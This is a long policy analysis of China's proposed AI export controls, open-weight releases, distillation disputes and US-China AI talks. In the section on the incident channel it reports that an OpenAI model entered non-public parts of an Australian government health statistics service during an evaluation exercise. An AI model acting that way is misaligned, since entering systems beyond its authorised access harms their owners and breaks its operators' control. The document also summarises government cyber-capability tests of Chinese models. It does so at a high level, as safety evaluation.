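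If the bank wants the unpublished model on its own servers, perhaps because its regulator requires customer data to stay on its premises, the developer would be exporting restricted technology and would need a licence. The developer could avoid most of the delay by running the model in its own data centre in Indonesia, because the ministry treats a company's own cloud abroad as a lower risk and proposes to license it automatically. This might work just as well for a bank that only wants the data to stay in the country.

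If the developer has already published the weights, the bank can download them and nobody needs a licence, because the ministries exempt technology that has "already" (已) entered the public domain through open source or academic papers.

| Route | Must the developer register now? | Licence under the draft | Can the developer cut the bank off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| API | Apparently not | None | Yes, at any time |
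| Unpublished model on the bank's servers | Yes | Ordinary licence | Only partly, by contract or by withholding updates |
| Unpublished model on the developer's own cloud in Indonesia | Probably | Automatic licence | Yes |
| Download of published weights | No | None | No |

The first publication of a model is the difficult case. The automatic licences for open release, approved more or less on filing (即报即出), imply that the first release of a restricted model is an export that needs a licence, although every later download does not. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) says only that such exports "could qualify" for automatic licensing. A developer would want to know whether an official can ever refuse, and whether publishing on a Chinese website counts as an export when foreigners can download from it.

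The registration rule fits open release even less well. An open licence permits people abroad to use Chinese technology, and that permission requires registration. But the form must name the recipient and the country, and the developer of an open model cannot know either.

The prohibited list poses a harder problem, because an automatic licence cannot help with technology that nobody may export. The ministries would prohibit technology for generating malicious code, but they do not say whether this covers only specialised hacking tools or also general-purpose models that are good at it. Z.AI's GLM-5.3, which turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks in the test described earlier, was downloadable while the draft was open for comment, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). The public-domain exclusion now puts those weights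 outside the controls, whatever the model can do.

The ministries would regulate published weights less strictly than a private installation at an identified bank, even though published weights are the easiest form of a dangerous model for a criminal to get and the hardest to recall. The draft would therefore do little to keep dangerous abilities from spreading. It would be more effective at keeping unpublished technology inside Chinese companies, including the methods for training a model and running a large cluster, which a new entrant would need but most users would not.

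### How Beijing defends the draft, and how others read it

The spokesperson called the revision routine and said it was not aimed at any country, region or company. The ministries have changed the catalogue several times since 2001. The spokesperson added that other major economies also control AI, solar and biomedical technology, and that most Chinese AI would remain free to export. Besides open release and companies' own clouds, the ministry proposes automatic licences for joint research that uses foreign resources, work on international standards, and sending chip designs abroad for manufacture. The last is a practical concession, since Chinese chip designers still need foreign factories.

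The claim that the draft doesn't target any country is fairly strong. Its rules vary by technology and mode of delivery, so a bank in Jakarta would face the same basic rule as one in New York. American chip controls, by contrast, depend heavily on the destination. The one exception is that the ministry promises "more convenience and support" for exports that members of WAICO need for capacity-building, sharing technology and making rules together. Indonesia belongs to WAICO, though a bank's purchase may not qualify. Singapore, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates do not belong, so some of the countries that could make the best use of Chinese training methods would have less favourable access to them, though they could presumably improve it by joining.

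Outside observers tend to put less weight on safety. A Reuters report carried by AsiaOne described the proposal as China's latest move to limit transfers of tools it considers vital to national security and competition with Washington. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) discussed the effect on Chinese companies expanding abroad, which could face more clearly defined restrictions.

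Chinese commentary for a Chinese audience comes close to the foreign critics' view that the draft also protects an advantage. Nanfengchuang wrote that China had entered a new stage that puts "technological sovereignty first" (技术主权优先). The analysts Global Times interviewed said China used to depend on imported technology but now exports it too, and must prevent core technologies from leaving the country. China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026) likewise listed protecting core technologies among the aims, alongside national security and openness. The safety argument may still be sincere, since the cyber entries are hard to explain without it.

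Some official messaging still presented China as open. On 12 November, a Global Times commentary contrasted China's openness with tighter American chip limits and said that China had not built "another wall" in response. That is a fair description of Chinese open models, but Beijing was then asking the public how high to set the thresholds for its own export controls, in a consultation that closed three days later.

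### What Washington did with its own models

The ministry's appeal to international practice has some basis. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule put the weights of advanced closed models under export control for the first time. It applied above a threshold of 10^26 training operations and exempted models with published weights. The Chinese draft uses the same threshold and a similar exemption, though the American rule had no test for parameters or rank. Companies never had to comply with the American rule, and by June 2026 the Commerce Department had not issued a replacement, according to a bulletin of 22 June 2026 from Shenzhen's commerce promotion centre.

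By then Washington had used its powers much more bluntly. On 12 June 2026, the same bulletin reports, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models were under export control with immediate effect. The order covered every place outside the United States and every foreigner inside it, and required a separate licence for each transaction. Anthropic could not comply while keeping the service running, so within hours it cut off all its customers, including Americans. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. Research laboratories and businesses around the world lost access to models they had built into their work.

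The Commerce Department later revoked the order, as the centre's bulletin of 6 July reported. The order had lasted less than a month, but that was enough to show foreign governments that access to an American model could end on a Friday evening without notice.

On 17 June, foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian was asked about American plans to blacklist more than a hundred Chinese companies. He said Washington should stop stretching the concept of national security too far and turning trade and technology into weapons. Four months later, the commerce ministry cited other countries' controls as a reason for China's own.

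For ordinary users abroad, the Chinese draft is milder than the American order of June in almost every respect. It does not restrict access to services, it sets out its criteria in advance, and it gave companies a month to object. But the American order lasted only weeks, while the Chinese catalogue is permanent law that the ministries can extend at any time, and the next revision could remove the exemption for APIs. A country deciding how far to rely on either supplier would have to consider what each government could restrict in future as well as what it restricts now.

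### What companies keep back themselves

Chinese companies can also withhold technology without an order from Beijing. Alibaba introduced Qwen4-Max in mid-November 2026 and said that it rivalled the best American models, but did not release the weights, as Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). It had published a version of the earlier Qwen3.8-Max. If Qwen4-Max is as good as Alibaba says, it would count as a top-ten model under the draft, and Alibaba would need a licence to install it on a foreign customer's servers, but not to sell it by API. The draft would therefore restrict Alibaba little if it wanted to keep the weights private anyway, which is normal for a company that has spent heavily on training.

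Moonshot made a different choice with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. It removed material on cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse. The Next Web (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The released model was still much better at hacking than its predecessor, which had scored 33%. Removing knowledge from training is harder to reverse than teaching a model to refuse, but someone with the right data and enough chips could restore at least part of that knowledge.

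The weights of K3.1 Pro became public on 4 November, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) by the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka. The registration duty had existed for nearly three weeks by then and evidently did not stop the release. Moonshot's filtering also directly addressed the danger that worries the ministries most, a danger that their tests for size and rank do not measure.

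Companies' decisions could soon affect foreign users more than the catalogue does. The ministries can make it easy to publish a model, but they have not proposed requiring it. If other Chinese developers follow Alibaba, a foreign government such as Indonesia's that wants to run the best Chinese model on its own machines will need the developer's consent before it needs Beijing's.

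## Does China gain from keeping new entrants out?

China would gain something from keeping other states out of frontier AI, but for now it probably gains more from letting AI spread. It is some months behind the United States, short of chips, and popular abroad largely because its companies give models away. The opposite view is common, because China and the United States are the only states with frontier AI and might be expected to want to keep it that way. China's interest in exclusion would grow if it caught up, or if the spread of powerful models began to hurt it.

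### What exclusion could give China

Safety is the most respectable reason for a cap on new entrants. Each additional developer is another place where a criminal or spy might get a model that can break into computers or help make a pathogen. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this by assuming that an attacker obtains the capability from each source at a constant rate. The rates of independent sources add up. If an attacker would need two years on average to get the capability from one source, two such sources would cut the average wait to one year, and eight would cut it to three months.

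But when one source publishes its model, the wait drops to almost nothing, whatever the other seven do, and Chinese companies have been publishing theirs. As long as Moonshot and Z.AI publish near-frontier models, keeping France or South Korea out would do little to protect China.

China also has territorial disputes with two nearby rivals, Japan and India, and a frontier model would help either country with intelligence, cyber operations and weapons design. Japan can get much of this help from American companies, so a ban on training its own models might not weaken it greatly. The ban would matter more to India, which has no alliance with Washington and saw in June 2026 how suddenly the United States could cut off access to a model.

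Countries that cannot build frontier AI must get it from someone, which gives the supplier influence. The legal scholar Zhang Huibin argues that countries that adopt Chinese open models will accept the technical standards and governance norms that come with them, which he calls "using technology to carry rules" (以技术带规则). Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, quote him as saying that this lasts longer than exporting rules on their own. His argument seems plausible for software formats and safety tests, but it is less plausible for politics, since a ministry in Brasília can run a Chinese model without adopting Beijing's view of free speech.

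Finally, fewer frontier states would make any later agreement easier to negotiate and check. Two states have only one bilateral relationship to manage, and that number rises to 28 with eight states. China would also have a selfish reason to prefer two, because most of the other states that could reach the frontier are friendly to the United States.

### The states that could enter

Six states have some of the strongest combinations of money, engineers and access to chips outside the two holders. The table shows their 2024 votes on China's UN resolution about peaceful uses of technology.

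| State | Evidence of capacity | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Leads in the memory used in AI chips; Nvidia agreed in October 2025 to supply more than 260,000 AI chips | US ally; voted against |
| Japan | SoftBank's capital; major makers of chipmaking machines and materials | US ally; voted against |
| United Kingdom | Google DeepMind's headquarters, though the owner is American; a public supercomputer with about 5,400 AI chips | US ally; voted against |
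| France | Mistral, which trains its own models; plentiful nuclear electricity | US ally that wants more independence; voted against |
| India | Many engineers; subsidised chips; Sarvam's models | No alliance, but a rival of China; abstained |
| United Arab Emirates | Money, energy and a 70-billion-parameter model trained from scratch; US permission to buy up to 35,000 top chips | US security partner with close Chinese trade ties; voted for |

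South Korea has perhaps the clearest path. Its Nvidia order, spread over several years, is for the government and four companies, and includes 60,000 chips for the internet company Naver. Those 60,000 are more than enough for a 10^26 training run, which would take Britain's public supercomputer about a year and a half. But a frontier laboratory needs more than chips, and none of the six has shown that it can keep up with the best American models.

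The French company Mistral wants to keep competing in AI. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes Mistral as strongly committed to open weights, which it presents as a way for France to gain sovereignty in AI through international collaboration. A French government that believed this would be reluctant to agree to give up frontier training. Mistral would also compete directly with the Chinese companies that publish their models.

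A cap on these six would help China's security more than that of the United States. Four are American allies, and India and the United Arab Emirates lean more towards the United States than China on defence. China's partners in WAICO have much less capacity to lose. The United States would therefore mostly be holding back its own friends, while China would be giving up the possibility of a Russian or Brazilian frontier model, which may never be built.

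A treaty would also give China a say over new entrants. Washington can already slow most of these states by refusing or delaying licences for chips, and China has no comparable power over them. With a treaty, China would have a say in whether the United States helps South Korea train a frontier model, for example.

The United States might gain more commercially than China. Japanese, British and South Korean ministries that could not buy a frontier model at home would mostly buy an American one. Some foreign capital would also go to American companies. SoftBank is already among OpenAI's largest shareholders, and the Emirati fund MGX has invested in the company too. But Nvidia would lose sales if countries stopped building the largest clusters, while Huawei would lose little because it has few chips to sell them. On these facts, China would gain more in security and the United States more in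 customers, so the two would probably want different caps.

### What China would lose

A country in second place benefits when others catch up with the leader. If South Korea or France produced a model as good as OpenAI's, American companies would have to cut their prices or share their customers. China would lose less, because many of those customers will not buy Chinese AI. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that Australia banned DeepSeek's products from federal systems in February 2025 and that the Czech government adopted a similar restriction that July. In October 2026 the US government ordered its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI, according to Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

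Chinese open models also put pressure on American companies at home. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* finds that open models match closed ones on several economically valuable tasks at much lower prices, and that some American firms have moved work to Chinese models. Use of closed models also grew after DeepSeek R1 came out, so the pressure has not been ruinous. Chinese open models have also gained support in American industry. When officials in Washington considered restrictions, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad limits on open models, according to an article in the American journal Lawfare.

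Supporting a cap would be awkward for China at the United Nations, where it has spent years winning votes for wider access to technology. Chinese scholars make the same case in the press. In *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness*, Xiao Qian warns that raising barriers to entry in the name of national security could stifle AI development around the world. She is writing about American suspicion of China, but a Korean official could use the same argument against Beijing.

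China also relies on chip technology from several of the states it would be excluding. South Korean companies lead in making the high-bandwidth memory used in AI chips, and chip factories depend on Japanese materials and machines. American rules already restrict some of this trade. South Korea and Japan would have even less reason to resist those rules if China were campaigning to keep them out of frontier AI.

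### What distillation shows about China's position

How Chinese companies view distillation is a good test of whether they still have a follower's interests. A follower wants to learn from the leader's models and calls this normal, while a leader sees it as losing the value of its investment to competitors.

On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American AI models on an industrial scale. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), they say that the six companies extracted billions of tokens from these models, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The companies allegedly avoided regional blocks by using grey-market proxies called transfer stations, and had teams of developers share premium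 subscriptions. The agencies say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. They call distillation the core of these companies' AI development.

Part of the agencies' account of DeepSeek cannot be right as written. They say the company distilled models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after V3 and R1 first came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3 and R1.

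Chinese distillation of American models is well documented. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports its findings. In one case, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples to further train an Alibaba model. In another, Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese. Reuters also found that Beijing encourages distillation to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, though government documents do not tell companies to distil American models. These findings are good evidence that the practice is widespread, but a few thousand answers amount to far less data than the billions of tokens in the American accusation.

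China's commerce ministry replied that distillation is a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, and threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that the agencies gave no evidence, and that the ministry claimed in July that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. The ministry cited this as a double standard but did not ask the American companies to stop, which suggests it still thinks Chinese companies gain more from distillation than they lose.

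Chinese officials had been a little more flexible in private. At talks in Chengdu in July, they told the US Commerce Department that they were open to acting against distillation that amounted to intellectual property theft, but they made no concrete commitments.

It is harder to say how much distillation has helped. One American official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason China has narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Chinese "can never get ahead of us" by distilling, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). He is probably right about a company that only distills, but a follower can still lead at particular tasks. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) reports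 that Kimi K3 overtook Fable 5 on a well-known leaderboard for building web interfaces within a day of its release.

Keeping out new entrants would require the same measures that Washington already uses or recommends against Chinese companies. To stop a laboratory in Abu Dhabi from catching up, for example, the holders of frontier models would have to check who buys access to their models, watch for bulk copying and limit chip sales. If China endorsed these measures against others, it would have a weaker case against their use on Chinese companies. A company in Abu Dhabi can also distil a published Chinese model directly, so China would have more reason to stop distillation if its models became the ones most worth copying.

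### Why Beijing has allowed open releases

American pressure may have helped make open models attractive. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) measured how often developers "forked" language-model projects on GitHub, or made their own copies to work on. Around major US policy events, weekly forks rose by 0.143 per project for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for American ones. The difference was greatest around controls on computing power. The result is consistent with developers turning to technology they can keep when they fear losing access to other technology, but it does not prove that the controls caused the rise, because Chinese open models were also improving quickly.

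The shortage of chips also encourages Chinese companies to publish their models. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% of America's computing power, according to Cheung and Wang. Publishing a model lets users run it on their own hardware, which leaves the company more chips for training. It also helps Chinese chipmakers, who can adapt their products to a model when they have its weights. Government support has also mattered, but Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues warn in *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) that it is not guaranteed to continue.

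Beijing has also judged the risks acceptable so far. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that officials could have stopped the release of Kimi K3 and chose not to. He doubts that fear of dissidents will change their minds. Running the best models at full capacity can require millions of dollars' worth of hardware, and anyone using one to organise a revolt would still have to reach people over closely monitored networks. Companies also build some political controls into their models before releasing them.

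Cyberattacks are a more likely trigger. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K3 shortly before its weights were released. In one test, models had to turn 41 known flaws in the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for Z.AI's GLM-5.2, which had been the strongest open model. But it never managed to run the attacker's own code, the most serious outcome, while the best American models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

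The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the attack's 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so a real company would be harder to break into. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any part of the attack.

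These scores help to explain why Beijing allowed the release. Kimi K3 was useful to attackers, but the US government already had something better, and many lesser criminals could not afford to run the full model. A senior engineer at Z.AI made much the same argument to Cheung and Wang. The argument was stronger in July, before GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox. UK AISI has also found that open models now lag in cyber tests by less than the six to ten months it measured in 2025.

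Mark Witzke, a technology policy researcher at the University of California San Diego, expects Beijing to reconsider as open models approach the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos, the model whose hacking skill alarmed Washington in April. He says in Shen (2026), *China weighs open-weight AI's security risks against national tech innovation strategy*, that China "may make the same calculation as the US". Webster is more cautious, pointing out that foreign governments could attack Chinese systems before these models existed, and that a model threatens China only when somebody has the skill, computers and motive to use it. But he thinks a disaster traced to a Chinese model could damage the country's reputation, much as the Covid pandemic did.

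Leaders might also act if a model were shown to have helped design a new pathogen, even if the work was done safely in a laboratory. They could still choose a measure short of a ban, such as requiring developers to remove dangerous material from the training data.

Being behind also gives Beijing some warning. Several Chinese experts told Webster that the Americans would probably run into any extraordinary danger first, which would give Chinese officials time to block a release or require a fix. If China caught up, it would lose this warning time just as its own models became more dangerous.

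Some Chinese scholars already want firmer limits. Huang Li proposes a negative list that would bar developers from publishing a model if people could use it to work out how to make parts of a biological or chemical weapon, or to find flaws in computer systems. Taken literally, the clause about flaws would cover most good programming models. At the Supreme People's Court's roundtable in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested three tiers. Developers of basic models would only have to file paperwork, frontier models would face export controls and a security assessment, and technology central to national security would in principle stay closed. The October export draft adopts the idea of controlling frontier technology, but it would restrict open releases much less than Chen's middle tier would.

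### When restricting would pay

A small example shows how China's best policy could change. The numbers are illustrative, and only the comparison between the two policies matters. China can publish its best models, or offer them only as a service and to approved buyers. Let *g* be the number of months China trails the United States, and *m* the harm China would suffer if a published model were misused.

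Spreading = 4 + g/2 − m

Restricting = 6 − g/2 − m/2

If China spreads its models, it gains 4 points from users, goodwill and votes. It gains another half a point for each month it is behind, because outside improvements and lower American profit margins help a follower more than a leader. If China restricts its models, an exclusive model is worth 6 points when China has caught up, and half a point less for each month it is behind, because customers can buy a better one from an American company. Restricting prevents only half of the misuse, because some attackers will find another model.

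| Situation (illustrative) | Spreading | Restricting | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months behind, misuse costs 2 | 5 | 2 | Spread |
| 2 months behind, misuse costs 2 | 3 | 4 | Restrict |
| 6 months behind, misuse costs 10 | −3 | −2 | Restrict |
| 2 months behind, misuse costs 10 | −5 | 0 | Restrict |

China should restrict whenever the gap in months, *g*, is less than 2 + *m*/2, where *m* is the harm from misuse. If *m* is 2, China should restrict once the gap falls below three months. If the gap stays at six months, China should restrict once *m* exceeds 8.

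New entrants affect the share of misuse that China could prevent by restricting its models. Suppose that China is six months behind and the harm from misuse is 10. If France and South Korea published models as good as China's, restricting might prevent only a tenth of the misuse. The payoff from restricting would fall from −2 to −6, and China would do better to keep publishing. If an agreement stopped others from publishing such models and raised the share to nine tenths, the payoff would rise to 2. If China kept publishing, the same agreement would not reduce misuse, because attackers could still download the Chinese model. China's safety interest in limiting others would therefore arise mostly after it had restricted its own releases.

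The gap between the best Chinese and American models is the easiest of these quantities to measure. Evaluators could run the same private tests on both countries' models, including unreleased ones, and they would need separate figures for hacking, biology and general ability. The cost of misuse would have to be estimated from incidents in which Chinese hospitals or power companies lost money to attackers using a Chinese model. Beijing probably knows more about these losses than anyone outside China.

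Researchers could estimate the share of misuse that restricting a model prevents by watching what attackers do when they lose access to it. Commey's baseline assumes that sophisticated attackers take about 1.05 years on average to find an adequate substitute, and ordinary defenders 1.43 years. These assumptions illustrate how withholding a model can hurt the people who fix software more than the people who attack it. Commey compares four release policies and finds that each is best under some plausible values, so the exact thresholds here don't deserve much weight either.

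The 4 and the 6 are partly commercial. Alibaba's releases are the closest thing to an experiment. It sold the strongest Qwen 3.6 model only through its API, then published the top version of Qwen 3.8 while seeking a share of other hosts' revenue, and later kept Qwen4-Max closed. Its earnings from the three would show how much a large Chinese company gains from keeping a model exclusive, but not how much the foreign ministry values a vote at the United Nations.

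### Who in China would want exclusion?

The ministries would not all put the same numbers in this table. When both responded to the American accusation on 9 September, the commerce ministry attacked Washington's "technological hegemony" and threatened to retaliate. The foreign ministry's spokesperson, Mao Ning, also rejected the charge but called for more cooperation between two major AI powers, ABC News reported. Their roles explain some of the difference. The commerce ministry runs the export catalogue and would gain power from tighter controls, while the foreign ministry would have to explain a cap to the governments whose votes it has won.

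The commerce ministry takes a hard line on controlling what Chinese companies may sell, but it also wants foreign markets to stay open to them. In October it protested against the American ban on Chinese AI in federal agencies and asked Washington to make good use of the two countries' AI dialogue.

The security bodies' views are harder to determine because they say little in public about particular models. In their talks with developers about limiting advanced models, officials raised the idea of treating leaks or theft of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law. *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), from the hawkish Washington think tank FDD, interprets the talks as a sign of growing concern about hacking. The talks could equally reflect a wish to stop foreigners from buying or copying Chinese technology.

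Companies disagree about openness because they make money in different ways. ByteDance, which has a huge audience for its own apps, keeps its Doubao models closed. Z.AI closed its flagship model in 2024 but returned to open releases after DeepSeek's success. Li Zixuan, a product director there, said that openness brings fame, which brings paying customers, and that Americans "just don't accept your API" from a Chinese company that is not open. In January 2026, Chinese media described a split at Alibaba between engineers who wanted to publish full weights and managers who cared more about API revenue.

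None of these companies appears to have asked for a cap on other countries. ByteDance might benefit from one if it kept free foreign models off the market. Moonshot and Z.AI would no longer have to compete with Mistral, but the rules needed to stop Mistral could make it harder for them to publish their own models.

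## What have China and the United States agreed about AI between themselves?

China and the United States have agreed to hold talks about AI and to warn each other of serious AI incidents. They have not publicly agreed on any limit on other countries' AI. Most statements that suggest a joint policy come from the American side, chiefly Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and Chinese accounts confirm only some of them.

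| Contact in 2026 | Reported by both governments | Reported only by the American side | Reported only by the Chinese side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing summit, May | Talks about AI, with more to come | A planned protocol to keep powerful models from non-state actors | A formal announcement of a dialogue between the governments |
| New York talks, 20 September | AI was on the agenda | A proposal for incident alerts; no discussion of chip controls | Nothing specific |
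| White House summit, 24 September | An AI dialogue, a November round and an incident channel | A decision to call AI "super intelligence" | Xi's proposal to prevent "misuse and abuse" together |
| Bessent's speech, 10 November | Nothing new | Plans to exchange methods for testing models | Nothing |
| Shenzhen meeting, 19 November | Human control of AI, in very general terms | Human involvement in all military decisions that use AI | Xi's call to coordinate against AI safety risks |

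### From Beijing to Shenzhen

The two governments first held official talks on AI in May 2024. The talks ended without a joint statement or shared project, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. That November, the White House announced that both sides wanted humans to keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Trump administration then showed little interest in a broader AI dialogue until Trump visited Beijing in May 2026.

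During that visit Bessent told CNBC that "the two A.I. superpowers are going to start talking". He said they would set up a protocol of best practices to keep the most powerful models from non-state actors. He also thought Beijing was willing to discuss guardrails because the United States was ahead (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). Trump was less committed, telling Fox News that guardrails were possible but "a little hard" to agree on while the two countries were competing.

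China formally announced the dialogue on 19 May, when foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that the presidents had agreed to hold one between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). He did not mention a protocol or non-state actors. Two days earlier, the White House had published a fact sheet on the visit, but Geopolitechs noted that the White House had still not formally announced the dialogue.

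The next main contact was in Manhattan on 20 September, when Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice Premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang. Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he presented this as a way to communicate and nothing like a treaty. Greer said the talks excluded export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, an issue Beijing has long wanted to reopen. Li called the talks "not bad" and confirmed that they had covered AI. Xinhua's account did not address the American proposal.

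Four days later Xi was at the White House. Hours before the meeting, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. But in the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting, as reported in *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026), Trump said that AI concerns the future of humanity and that the two countries should strengthen cooperation on it.

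The outcomes published on 25 and 26 September are the closest the two governments have come to a joint text. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions, which nearly match. Each announces a dialogue to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, another round in or by November, and "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the White House also said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese version calls it AI throughout and gives no sign that China accepted the new name, though the name itself hardly matters.

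In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use future talks to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary of the dialogue did not mention such an exchange.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The next day Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not take major military action on its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI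 decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's account includes no such agreement. Bessent's report is plausible, since China also called for human control of weapons systems in its 2025 arms control white paper. But without a text, nobody can tell what counts as a major action or how much human involvement is enough.

Very little of this is visibly in operation, although the two governments have talked about AI several times. In mid-November they had not said publicly who would staff the incident channel, which incidents would qualify or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Nor had they announced a separate date for the November round, and the two accounts of the Shenzhen meeting do not make clear whether the leaders' conversation replaced it. The trade side moved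 faster. By 20 September Greer had said that the Board of Trade, a new body for negotiating tariff cuts, was operational.

### What an alert and a shared test would do

The channel is meant to let one government explain an AI accident before the other retaliates. In one accident in June 2026, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. If it had entered a Chinese ministry's network instead, the ministry's security staff would have seen an intrusion from American servers and might well have taken it for an American attack. If the channel worked, OpenAI would have told Washington, an American official would have told a named Chinese counterpart which servers were involved, and the ministry could have checked this against its own logs before anyone retaliated.

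Each step depends on something the governments have not publicly settled. The company has to report the incident quickly, though it may prefer to keep quiet. Officials have to know whether the incident is serious enough to pass on. The Chinese side has to believe the message, even though an attacker would also claim that the incident was an accident. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns that without shared criteria, either side could still misread a technical failure as an attack.

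Earlier hotlines between the two countries have not always worked. After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, therefore recommend regular meetings with a narrow scope, modelled partly on the two militaries' talks about safety at sea. Regular meetings help officials get to know each other before a crisis, but they can stop when relations worsen. China cancelled a round of the maritime talks in August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until April 2024.

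Exchanging testing practices could be useful even if neither country shows the other a model. For example, American evaluators could explain how they measure whether a model can carry out a long attack on a company network, and Chinese evaluators could run a similar test on their own models. Each government would then better understand what the other meant by "dangerous". Both would limit what they shared, because a good hacking test reveals something about the tester's own methods.

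Shared tests could also matter to other countries later. A rule against dangerous models needs a way to identify them, and a test that both frontier AI powers already used would be an obvious candidate. So far, Bessent has spoken only of the two countries' own advanced models.

### Keeping models from criminals, and from states

Bessent's May remark about non-state actors is the most explicit reference to third parties in any of these contacts. The closest Chinese statement came in September, when Xi said the two sides could "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI". He did not say whose misuse he meant. He could have meant misuse by terrorists, but Chinese officials could also describe American AI-enabled cyberattacks as misuse.

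A scholar at Tsinghua CISS, an international security centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, thinks the best opportunity for early cooperation between China and the United States is preventing non-state actors from misusing AI, starting with cyberattacks and biology. Another text from the centre warns that small groups or even individuals could gain abilities that only advanced state laboratories used to have, which would benefit neither country.

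A limit on non-state actors is much easier for China to accept than a limit on states, because the equal right China claims belongs to countries. Brazil, for example, could help keep hacking tools from criminal gangs without giving up any AI of its own. Every government could have the same duty, so the rule would not have to list which states may build frontier models. China would not have to tell a partner country that Chinese companies may train a model that the partner's companies may not.

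Resolution 1540, which China and the other members of the UN Security Council adopted unanimously in 2004, is a precedent from weapons control. It requires all states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state actors, which it defines as people or organisations "not acting under the lawful authority of any State". By that definition, a French company training a frontier model with its government's permission would not be a non-state actor, so a similar rule for AI would not cover it.

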